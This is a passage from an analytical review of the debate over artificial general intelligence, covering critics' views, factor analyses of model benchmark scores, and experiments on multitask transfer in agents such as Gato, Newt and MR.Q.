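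Marcus was more impressed by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the news that the model had built compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar game worlds, which he had spent nearly a decade urging researchers to pursue. He still denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also expected the model to do best where someone can check the answer. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024.

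Marcus asks whether what a system learned holds up when conditions change, whereas Chollet asks how much the system needs in order to learn. A system could learn quickly and still be fragile. Marcus's objection is easier to test, because one can vary a task the model already performs and see whether its success rate falls. He tentatively predicted such failures on the day of Astra's release, before he had evidence of them.

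Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how much data and computing power the models use. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet, or vast computing power for even the simplest query. It would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less than people have, yet learn and reason much better. Chollet's formula covers Bach's complaint about data but not the one about computing power. However, people would fail Bach's standard too, because it requires learning and reasoning much better than they do. A wasteful model that falls short of it could still be general in the sense that people are.

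Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, reported after using Astra that it worked faster than he could but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is a weak objection to generality, since a system that could do everything Goertzel does would be very general. The complaint about creativity is stronger, because a model that only recombines familiar methods should struggle with tasks that need a new one, and a long record of successes is least informative about such tasks. But this was Goertzel's impression from working with the model, and a fair test would have to specify in advance what counts as a new method.

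### Pretraining and evolution

One reply to Bach's comparison of a model's reading with a person's is that people don't start from nothing, because a baby inherits a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people, so one should compare a pretrained model with a newborn and count only what each learns from then on.

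The reply answers the simple complaint that models have read more than any person could. But it doesn't remove pretraining from Chollet's formula, which adds priors and experience together, so moving the web text from one to the other leaves the total unchanged. The important quantity is how much of the solution to a particular task each learner had at the start.

Comparing pretraining to evolution is reasonable for an unfamiliar grid puzzle, where a person and a model may both start with general ideas about shapes and counting. The comparison fails for tasks like drafting a contract or writing a Python program, where pretraining resembles schooling more than evolution. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, none of it about contract law, whereas a model's training text contains many contracts.

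Evolution also favoured animals that could learn during their lives. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes building AI systems with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns from watching and acting, and a controller switches between the two. The outer loop, which stands in for evolution, adjusts the controller and the agent's starting state to produce robust behaviour in the real world. Ordinary pretraining has no inner loop in which an agent learns over a lifetime. It adjusts the network to predict text, and any ability to learn from a prompt is a by-product. GPT-3's few-shot results showed that this ability can be substantial, so the difference in method weakens the analogy with evolution but doesn't settle how well the finished model learns.

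### Learning speed after pretraining

Someone who shows a model ten invoices in an unfamiliar format wants to know whether ten are enough. The number of web pages the developer used for pretraining makes no difference to that person, who doesn't have to supply them. So the efficiency that matters to users is how few examples the model needs after pretraining.

ARC Prize's own practice supports this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting only the actions a system takes in the new environment. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet responded to the results by bringing forward his AGI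 forecast and said progress was twice as fast as he had expected.

The reply works well for tasks that fit into one session, but less well for a job in which a person improves over months. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing", and that human experts have to rebuild them with new data when circumstances change. This is too strong if learning from a prompt counts as learning, but it is true of the models' parameters. An employee who learns a new invoice format on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, while a model with fixed parameters needs the examples again, or notes that it made about them.

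Quick learning on one task also doesn't show which other tasks a model will learn quickly. If a model needed only ten invoices to learn a task because its training text contained thousands of similar ones, it may need far more examples of an unusual kind of document.

### Able systems that no longer learn

If intelligence is defined by efficiency, as the speed of learning, then a program that can't learn anything new has no intelligence. This is odd, because such a program might still diagnose illnesses, draft laws and design bridges as well as the best specialists.

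*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) avoids this result by separating a stock from a flow. It defines acquisition efficiency as

ΔC ÷ W,

where ΔC is the useful structure that a system gains during a period of learning and W is the energy it dissipates in the process. A deployed system that has stopped learning gains nothing, so its acquisition efficiency is zero. The structure it already has, C, is unaffected, and the system can still behave intelligently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, reaches a similar position by a less formal route. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

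Chollet can answer that the frozen program is a product of intelligence. Its skills came from the training procedure and the engineers who ran it, and he would measure how efficiently that whole process acquired them. This answer is consistent, but it departs from how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". Doctors with a brain injury that stops them forming new memories may still diagnose patients expertly, and few people would say that the intelligence belongs to their past learning rather than to them.

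The objection shows that we shouldn't reserve the word "intelligence" for efficient learning, but it doesn't justify inferring that a program with many skills will acquire others. The imaginary program would be very useful to hospitals, parliaments and engineering firms, but its success there would give no reason to expect it to learn a newly invented card game.

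## The view that there is no single general ability to find

Agüera y Arcas thinks language models already have general ability, and Chollet thinks a long list of skills can't show it, but both treat general ability as something a system could have. Other researchers doubt that. Some argue that every intelligence is specialised, including the human kind. Some would measure how much a system can do and drop the idea of an underlying ability. Others think that no test can represent "everything", and that the term AGI mainly serves the people who promote it. Test scores are relevant to this dispute because, if models have a single general ability, those that do well on one test should tend to do well on the rest.

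### All intelligence is specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, consider two reasons for calling human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of task, such as planning a trip, climbing stairs and reasoning abstractly. The second is that people can train for very different jobs, from plumbing to medicine. The group thinks both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then offer humans as the prime example of it.

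People who hold this view argue that evolution fitted humans for the tasks that mattered to survival. We find walking easy and chess hard, but engineers found chess much easier to automate than walking. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that our sense of difficulty reflects our evolutionary history more than the tasks themselves. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. Programs that are not particularly hard to write now play far better than he does, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They also mention echolocation, which many animals do well and humans don't.

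The chess example is about level of skill rather than range. Our ancestors didn't need chess to survive, yet a child can learn it in an afternoon and may later learn law or welding. That is considerable breadth, even if a machine does each thing better. Echolocation is a better example of a limit on range, though some blind people learn to locate objects by clicking their tongues.

One argument for specialised machines is that a system that puts all its capacity into one task can usually do that task better than a system that divides its capacity among many. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a protein program built for a single task, and negative transfer, in which training on one task harms performance on another. They also note that some large models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, which they take as a sign that uniform generality doesn't work. But a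 model with specialised parts can still handle a broad range of tasks as a whole.

They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast an agent learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's position, except that they object to the word "general" and to using people as the benchmark. They don't specify which tasks count as useful.

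An agent that met this definition would have a wider range than most definitions of AGI require, so their disagreement with people pursuing AGI is largely about terminology. They reply that the terminology matters because researchers who believe humans are general will aim too low, by trying to imitate them.

LeCun also doubts that today's language models are a good basis for such an agent, and the SAI paper repeats his argument. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, its chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that checks its work and fixes its mistakes can do much better.

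### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that truly general intelligence is impossible. Under this theorem, all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for search methods in 1997, and the same reasoning applies to learning.

For example, suppose a hidden rule gives each of three objects a 0 or a 1, and a learner sees the first two values and must guess the third. There are eight possible rules. Whatever the first two values are, two rules fit them, and those two disagree about the third. So every way of guessing is right half the time, averaged over all eight rules. A learner that guesses according to a pattern does better than chance on the rules that follow it, and worse by the same total amount on the rest.

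The usual reply is that real tasks are not a uniform random sample of all possible tasks. Almost every possible rule has no pattern. If we write rules as strings of 0s and 1s, fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise. Photographs, sentences and proteins, by contrast, come from one physical world and share regularities, such as the tendency of nearby things to resemble each other. A method that exploits those regularities could do well on all of them, though it would do badly on patternless problems that never arise in practice.

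The theorem rules out a learner that is best at every task, but not one that is good at every task people are likely to ask for. Goldfeder's group partly accepts this, since the definition of SAI covers only useful tasks. They also offer a looser version of the argument, in which a fixed budget of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That version assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with any other, which is false if tasks share structure.

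Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because they could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

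Both claims may be true, but neither helps much in comparing two systems. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable given enough time and memory, but it doesn't learn to do so by itself. And any system, even an AI far better than today's, will handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

### Breadth without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate three assumptions that evaluators often make together: generality, that a system should perform well across many tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can represent the whole range; and realism, that success comes from a real inner property called intelligence. They argue that evaluation needs only the first, and they keep the word "generality" and drop "intelligence".

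Their definition is an average. Let Q describe how likely each task is to come up, and let f(t) be a model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. The model's generality is then

E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on translation and 0.3 on arithmetic, and its generality is its average score weighted by Q, the share of requests for each task. Its generality is 0.7 if two-thirds of the requests are for translation, but 0.5 if two-thirds are for arithmetic. The formula doesn't refer to an inner ability, but someone has to choose Q, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

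Two models can also have the same average score even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and define a further measure of generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes along the difficulty scale. Scattered successes give a large S and so a low score.

This measure is easy to misread because a more capable model can score lower. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and a stronger one solves every task up to difficulty 2, the formula gives the stronger model a generality of about 1.2 and the weaker one 3.5. 1/S describes how tightly a model's successes cluster, so a tester would need another number for how much the model can do.

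The paper's case against realism is partly empirical. Models that rank high on ARC-AGI don't always rank high on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on tests of practical tasks such as extracting names from text.

The rest is a thought experiment about three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for average performance across all three games and succeeds. The second trains it only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third assumes that all three games depend on a single "athletic intelligence", and fails because no such quantity can meet the games' conflicting demands. But the example stipulates this last failure. The successful robot is also supposed to have learned a representation that transfers across all the games, which is hard to tell apart from the shared inner property that the third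 engineer assumed.

Dhar and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for testing on many tasks. They conclude that, with n tasks and m questions on each, the error in a model's measured average shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). That would let a tester make up for having few tasks by asking more questions on each. However, an earlier line of the same proof contains a separate term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, however many questions each one has.

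Some people think intelligence must be real because people who excel at one thing often excel at others. Dhar's group replies that tasks with overlapping demands could produce the same pattern, and that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden cause. This is reasonable for describing a model's record, but forecasting how the model will do on tasks outside Q requires some idea of why it succeeded on tasks in Q.

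### No test of everything

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object to the concept itself. They write that AGI has no precise meaning, and that its definitions mostly suit the finances or beliefs of the people who use them. One of their examples is a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. They also think the term makes a program that is good only at predicting words from other words look able to end homelessness or solve climate change.

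A profit figure doesn't measure a range of abilities, but a self-serving definition of general ability doesn't show that no such ability exists. And calling word prediction "one thing" assumes an answer to the question Agüera y Arcas raised, whether predicting words well takes many abilities.

Their argument about benchmarks is older and stronger. In 2021 they wrote *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* with Inioluwa Deborah Raji and two others. Researchers were treating high scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as progress in vision generally, and high scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, as progress in understanding language. The paper argues that any such benchmark is a finite collection that particular people assembled for particular purposes, so it can't represent everything.

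A finite sample can be informative if it is drawn at random. An opinion poll of a thousand people, for example, can describe a country quite well because pollsters can draw names at random from a list of voters. Nobody has a list of all tasks, so the tasks in a benchmark are not a random sample, and scores on them may not reflect performance on tasks in general.

### How three tests can share a factor

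Researchers can check whether scores on the tests they have rise and fall together, even without a complete list of tasks. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed a single hidden quantity, *g*, to explain the correlations. Factor analysis is the family of methods for finding such quantities.

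Suppose that tests of reading, arithmetic and coding all correlate at 0.64 with each other across a large group of models. (At 1, two sets of scores would move together exactly, and at 0 there would be no linear relation.) Rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how much scores differ, is 1. The total variance is then 3. The single combination of tests that captures the most variance is their plain average, and it accounts for

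1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28

of the 3 units, or 76%. It is tempting to call this combination general ability.

Now suppose that each test correlates at 0.8 with the amount of computation that went into training. Two tests with nothing else in common would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is all the correlation there was. Among models with the same training computation, the remaining correlation is

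(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.

Within such a group, a model that reads well is no more likely than any other to code well. The factor still explains 76% of the variance in the full group because that group includes both small and large models.

Even a remaining correlation of zero wouldn't prove that there is no general ability. More computation might build one general ability that raises all three scores, or it might improve three unrelated skills at once. If computation completely determined the general ability, the remaining correlation would be zero in both cases.

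Overlap between the tests can also produce the same figure, a possibility the psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised against Spearman. If each test draws on a random 64 of 100 small, independent skills, two tests will share about 41 of them. The tests will then correlate at about 41 ÷ 64, or 0.64 again, even though none of the skills is general.

The percentage also depends on the method. The 76% comes from principal component analysis, which covers all the variance, including what is specific to each test. Factor analysis in the strict sense covers only the variance the tests share, and it would give 64% for the same data. Studies of language models use both methods, so a ten-point gap between two studies may reflect only the difference in method.

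### Common factors in model scores

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) removed near-copies from 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Models' scores on this factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion.

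Some of that high average comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 used questions from one collection, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability or short-term memory. The researchers had expected four abilities beneath the general one, but the data didn't fit, so they settled on a general factor and one weaker factor for knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, which is what the models learned in training.

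Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built with the same recipe, such as the versions of Llama 2. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and three together accounted for about 97%. The largest was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, and the other two emphasised mathematics and programming. Within each family, the largest component closely tracked scale, much as in the invented example, rising in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation.

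Ruan and colleagues also used their components to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Their prediction was accurate, though they used data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is better evidence for a shared ability than a percentage of variance, because the agent tests were not among the eight benchmarks. But programming ability contributed most to the forecast, so the result doesn't depend on general ability alone.

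Larger and newer samples give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) is one of them.

In the paper's factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, a single factor explains 75% of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the pattern comes from model size. The data were scores for 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.48, about the level in tests of people, after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict. So most of the common pattern remains after accounting for parameter count. But parameter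 count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores how much data a model was trained on, and a better measure might account for more of the pattern.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for scale. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tests share. An analysis that included parameter count found three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But that analysis also transformed the scores in a way that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. With the same transformation but without parameter count, the three factors were nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation apparently broke up the dominant factor, so this comparison is little evidence about scale.

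Scores on different benchmarks could also correlate because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Removing the trend over time reduced this to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Release date therefore doesn't fully explain the correlations, but model size might explain the rest, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

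The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. The component's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among models from the next six months, but each figure is based on only seven models. The share was 64% in the following period, when the first reasoning models appeared, based on four models and four benchmarks.

Krakauer also reports that most correlations turn negative once the common component is removed, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign that models trade one ability against another. But subtracting a model's overall level from its five scores would produce almost the same average through arithmetic alone. The remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on others. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation between the remainders is −0.25.

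There is better evidence that models differ in more than overall strength. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models on twelve benchmarks and finds that different skills benefit from different ways of allocating computation. Two developers with the same amount of computation could therefore produce models that are good at different things.

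### What a common factor would establish

If a common factor were stable, we could forecast a model's rank on a new benchmark from its scores on similar ones, and we could reasonably call one model more capable overall than another. We still wouldn't know whether the cause was a single ability, scale acting on many skills, or overlap between tests, or how far beyond similar benchmarks the forecast would hold. The benchmarks in these studies consist of written problems that people chose, so the results are not evidence for or against LeCun's claim about the space of all possible problems.

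A common factor also describes only the differences between models, not their absolute level. If every model lost twenty points on a test, the correlations would stay the same. If every model scored zero, the scores would have no variance and the test would drop out of the analysis, however important the ability it measured. Krakauer notes that a benchmark also becomes useless for this purpose once the leading models all approach full marks.

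*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, takes absolute level into account. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence that places a general factor above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score.

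GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A factor analysis of these scores would show GPT-5 ahead overall but would not show the weakness in memory that they share, because the models don't differ there.

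## Whether tasks learned together help each other

Correlated test scores can't show why a model that does well on one task also does well on another, but experimenters can study this more directly by training networks with and without certain tasks and comparing their performance on the rest. If learning one task makes a second easier, the network must be using something the two have in common, and it may do well on a further task that needs the same thing. But if the network only stores separate skills, having many of them is no reason to expect it to succeed on the next task.

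*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the goal of this research as an agent that builds up knowledge about objects, physical motion and the effects of actions, then adapts it to each task instead of learning a separate model every time. The extra tasks in Caruana's driving experiment were clearly relevant to steering, but recent agents learn dozens or hundreds of tasks together, many of which have no obvious connection to each other.

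### Help and interference in shared parameters

A network learns by changing its parameters in small steps. Each task has a gradient, the direction of change that increases its error fastest, and a step in the opposite direction reduces the error fastest. When two tasks share parameters, every step affects both. The usual method is to add the two gradients and step in the direction opposite to their sum.

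Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the gradients of its two tasks are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is

1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6.

Suppose two tasks learned together have gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is −0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the tasks need the same change and −1 that they need opposite changes. A step along the sum of the gradients, (0.4, 0.8), advances the first task by 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 and the second by 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4. A step along its own gradient would have advanced each task by 1, so each makes 60% less progress when they share a step.

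If the second gradient were (0.6, 0.8), the sum would be (1.6, 0.8) and each task would advance by 1.6, as if it had extra data of its own. If the second gradient were (0, 1), each task would advance by 1, as it would without the other task, which is the result we would expect if the skills were stored side by side.

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *One Model for All Tasks* that when the cosine is negative, which they call a gradient conflict, an update that improves one task degrades the other. This is true of a step along one task's gradient alone, which would set the other task back by 0.6 in the first example. A step along the sum of the two gradients can still help both tasks, unless one gradient is much larger than the other. If the first gradient were (3, 0), the sum would be (2.4, 0.8), and the step would set the second task back by 0.8.

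Something similar may happen in real training. Pu and colleagues trained an existing agent, UniZero, on eight Atari games at once. It soon mastered *Pong*, but on *Seaquest* and *Chopper Command* its scores rose and then collapsed. Around the time of the collapse, many of the network's units stopped responding to any input. The researchers think this happened partly because gradients from the easy games overwhelmed those from the hard ones.

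The most effective change tried was a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, so training on one game need not change the parameters used for another. The improved agent, ScaleZero, had a higher mean score over 26 Atari games than agents trained on one game each, but a lower median, so its higher mean comes from large gains on a minority of games.

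In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a warm-up phase to group games with similar gradients, then give each group its own network for processing images. All the games still share one central component. Over 26 Atari games, their single agent averaged 110.4% on a scale where 100% is human level, compared with 114.2% for a set of 26 single-game networks with twice as many parameters in total.

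Both designs reduce interference by sharing less between tasks. Sharing nothing would remove all interference, but also any chance that one task helps another. When one agent performs about as well as 26 separate networks, this shows that a single network can store 26 skills compactly, which is useful. It doesn't show that the tasks helped each other, because a network could get the same result by storing the skills without any skill aiding another.

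### A transfer score and its controls

The simplest transfer score for a task is

T = J − S,

where J is the score of a network that has also learned other tasks, and S is the score of a control network that has learned only this one. If T is positive, the other tasks helped. For Zhang and colleagues' agent, T is 110.4 − 114.2, or −3.8 percentage points. But the single-game networks had a different design, called STORM, so this figure mixes the effect of learning the games together with the effect of the design. A proper control has the same design and size.

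The control also needs the same data for the target task. If the multitask network gets 1,000 attempts at a new game and the control gets 500, T measures the effect of the extra practice as well as transfer.

Equal computation is harder to arrange because the multitask network has already trained extensively on other tasks. Experimenters can give both networks the same number of training steps on the new task, which tests whether the earlier learning helps. Alternatively, they can let the control use as much computation on the new task as the multitask network used on all its tasks, which tests whether the earlier learning helps more than extra training on the new task would. A multitask network can easily outperform the control in the first comparison but not in the second.

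Finally, the earlier training must exclude the target task. Some researchers now plan for this when they assemble their data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) presents a collection of 210 simulated control tasks, 200 for training and ten new tasks reserved for testing transfer.

### Gato

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network, Gato, on hundreds of tasks. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and it predicts the next item in a sequence. To use it for games and robots, they converted the data from every task into one kind of sequence.

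The researchers split text into fragments of words and gave each fragment a number. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, each of which took one place in the sequence. Button presses in a game were already whole numbers. Joint angles and motor forces vary continuously, so the researchers rounded each to one of 1,024 numbered levels. A recording of a robot then became a sequence that alternated between what it saw and what it did. The network learned to predict the words and the actions.

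To play a game, Gato receives the current screen as part of the sequence and predicts the next action, which ordinary software converts back into a button press. Recorded play at the start of the sequence can indicate which task to do. Gato used the same 1.2 billion parameters for all 604 tasks, with no separate output layer for each.

Gato learned control tasks by imitating recordings of an expert, usually another program that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning. It trained on more than 63 million demonstrations. This is a lot of task-specific supervision, since somebody first had to build or train an expert for Gato to imitate.

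The recordings for DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles, are an exception because they came from a single agent that had trained on only 18 tasks and then attempted 255 without further training. Gato learned from 254 of these and performed nearly as well as that agent on more than 200. But this "expert" had never practised most of the tasks, and any ability it had to handle unfamiliar ones existed before Gato copied it.

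Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato's pretraining transferred to four held-out tasks from different domains, including the Atari game *Boxing*. Gato received demonstrations of each new task and trained further on them, so these were not zero-shot tests. The researchers compared it with the same kind of network starting from random parameters. Pretraining did not help on *Boxing*, and some comparisons showed negative transfer.

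A test on a real robot arm went much better. After further training on demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. The gap of almost 60 percentage points is strong evidence that Gato's earlier training helped. But that training had included the same kind of arm stacking blocks of other colours, so the new task was close to an old one.

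### De Freitas's claim and what followed

Within two days of Gato's release, a columnist at The Next Web compared it to a console that stores 600 games, rather than a single game that can be played in 600 ways. De Freitas, one of Gato's senior researchers, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", a claim that Marcus later attacked. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints the thread. De Freitas's idea of scale covered more than size. He listed safety, efficiency, better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data among the problems that remained, and wrote that solving them would deliver AGI.

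There was some evidence for de Freitas's optimism. Reed and colleagues had trained Gato at three sizes, and the larger versions did better on tasks from the training set. But a larger model would do better on those tasks even if learning them together did not help. The case for general ability needed transfer to increase with scale, and there was little evidence of this on the four held-out tasks. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated surroundings, judged later that year that Gato did not yet fully benefit from putting its tasks in one framework.

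Nobody seems to have settled the question by building a much larger Gato. In February 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. Training such agents from scratch takes a lot of computation, and researchers had begun to build on models that others had already pretrained on text and images.

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) takes a language model that also accepts images and trains it further on handling objects, finding its way through buildings, playing video games and operating software. In simulated homes that were not in its training data, the resulting agent picked up objects successfully 83% of the time. It beat an agent trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state, which no camera could supply. But the language model already had a lot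 of knowledge, and the comparison doesn't separate the contribution of that knowledge from any help the control tasks gave one another.

So scale did matter, though mostly through pretraining on text and images. De Freitas's claim was broad enough to include this, but this kind of scaling is not evidence that a network becomes general by imitating experts on more and more tasks.

### Newt

Another limit of imitation is that the learner can do little better than the demonstrations. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, therefore tried to train a single agent on 200 simulated tasks by reinforcement learning. The tasks cover walking and running, handling objects with a robot arm, navigating mazes, and playing arcade games. The standard version of the agent, Newt, has only 20 million parameters.

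Newt receives a list of numbers describing its situation and an instruction such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location". An existing language model, which stays fixed, turns the instruction into a vector **g**. Newt then compresses the situation into an internal state **z** and makes three predictions about any action **a** it might take:

- the next internal state, **z**′ = d(**z**, **a**, **g**)
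- the immediate reward, r = R(**z**, **a**, **g**)
- the total future reward, q = Q(**z**, **a**, **g**).

Together these make up a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Before it acts, Newt uses the model to simulate a few steps of many possible plans. It scores each plan by adding up the predicted rewards and an estimate of later rewards, then carries out the start of a plan that scores well. After acting, it compares its predictions with what happened and adjusts its parameters.

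Newt uses the same functions d, R and Q for all 200 tasks, so it can identify its task only from the situation and **g**. Some tasks look identical at the start. For example, two use the same desk and robot, and without an instruction the agent can't determine which object to move. Newt's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.438 with instructions and 0.371 without them.

Newt still had a lot of help with each training task. Besides a reward, it received 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, which made up half of its data throughout training. Hansen and colleagues collected them from 200 specialist agents, each trained on one task for 5 million steps. Together the specialists took a billion steps, ten times as many as Newt. Newt is thus partly a way of combining 200 specialists in one network, and its score on the training tasks is weak evidence of how well it would do without them.

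The transfer test is much more informative. Hansen and colleagues held out 20 tasks, some with bodies Newt had never controlled, and trained a copy of Newt on each without demonstrations. They compared these copies with an agent trained from scratch.

| Practice on the new task | From scratch (S) | Newt (J) | Transfer score (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.013 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.480 | 0.868 | 0.388 |

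This comparison meets most of the conditions for a fair test, because the tasks were new, both agents had the same practice on them, and the averages cover five repetitions. Learning the 200 tasks clearly helped Newt learn others. It helped less with doing them without practice, where Newt scored only 0.192.

Newt's advantage took 100 million steps of earlier training, though, a thousand times as many as it later used on each new task. Someone with only 20 new tasks could instead have given each one 5 million extra steps of practice, without needing the specialists' demonstrations. The earlier training is worthwhile only if it helps with many later tasks. T also depends on when it is measured, because an agent that starts from scratch might catch up with enough practice.

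### MR.Q and the value of planning

Newt's success could come from its planning or from what it learns by predicting. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these possibilities by testing an agent called MR.Q. Like Newt, MR.Q learns to predict the next internal state and the reward, but it uses these predictions only during training, to make its internal states more informative. When it acts, it chooses an action directly from its internal state without simulating anything, so researchers call it model-free.

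Obando-Ceron and colleagues mostly trained for 10 million steps, a tenth as many as Hansen and colleagues used for Newt. In separate runs on each of the benchmark's ten domains, MR.Q matched or beat Newt. When one agent had to learn all 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster at first, scoring 0.11 after 2 million steps compared with Newt's 0.08. The two finished at about the same level, but MR.Q needed less computing time. So an agent can learn this many tasks together without planning, at least where the tasks are short.

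They then held out 28 tasks and trained both agents on each one separately. Before any practice on these tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 and Newt scored 0.09. After 200,000 steps, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt scored 0.55, with MR.Q ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. Both agents had already learned 200 other tasks, so this comparison gives two values of J and none of S. MR.Q may have gained more from its earlier training, or it may learn any task faster.

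They also removed the part of MR.Q that forms internal states, leaving a plain agent that receives the raw numbers and the encoded instruction. This agent also matched or beat Newt in the four domains they tested, which makes Newt look less impressive. MR.Q beat the plain agent in three of the four.

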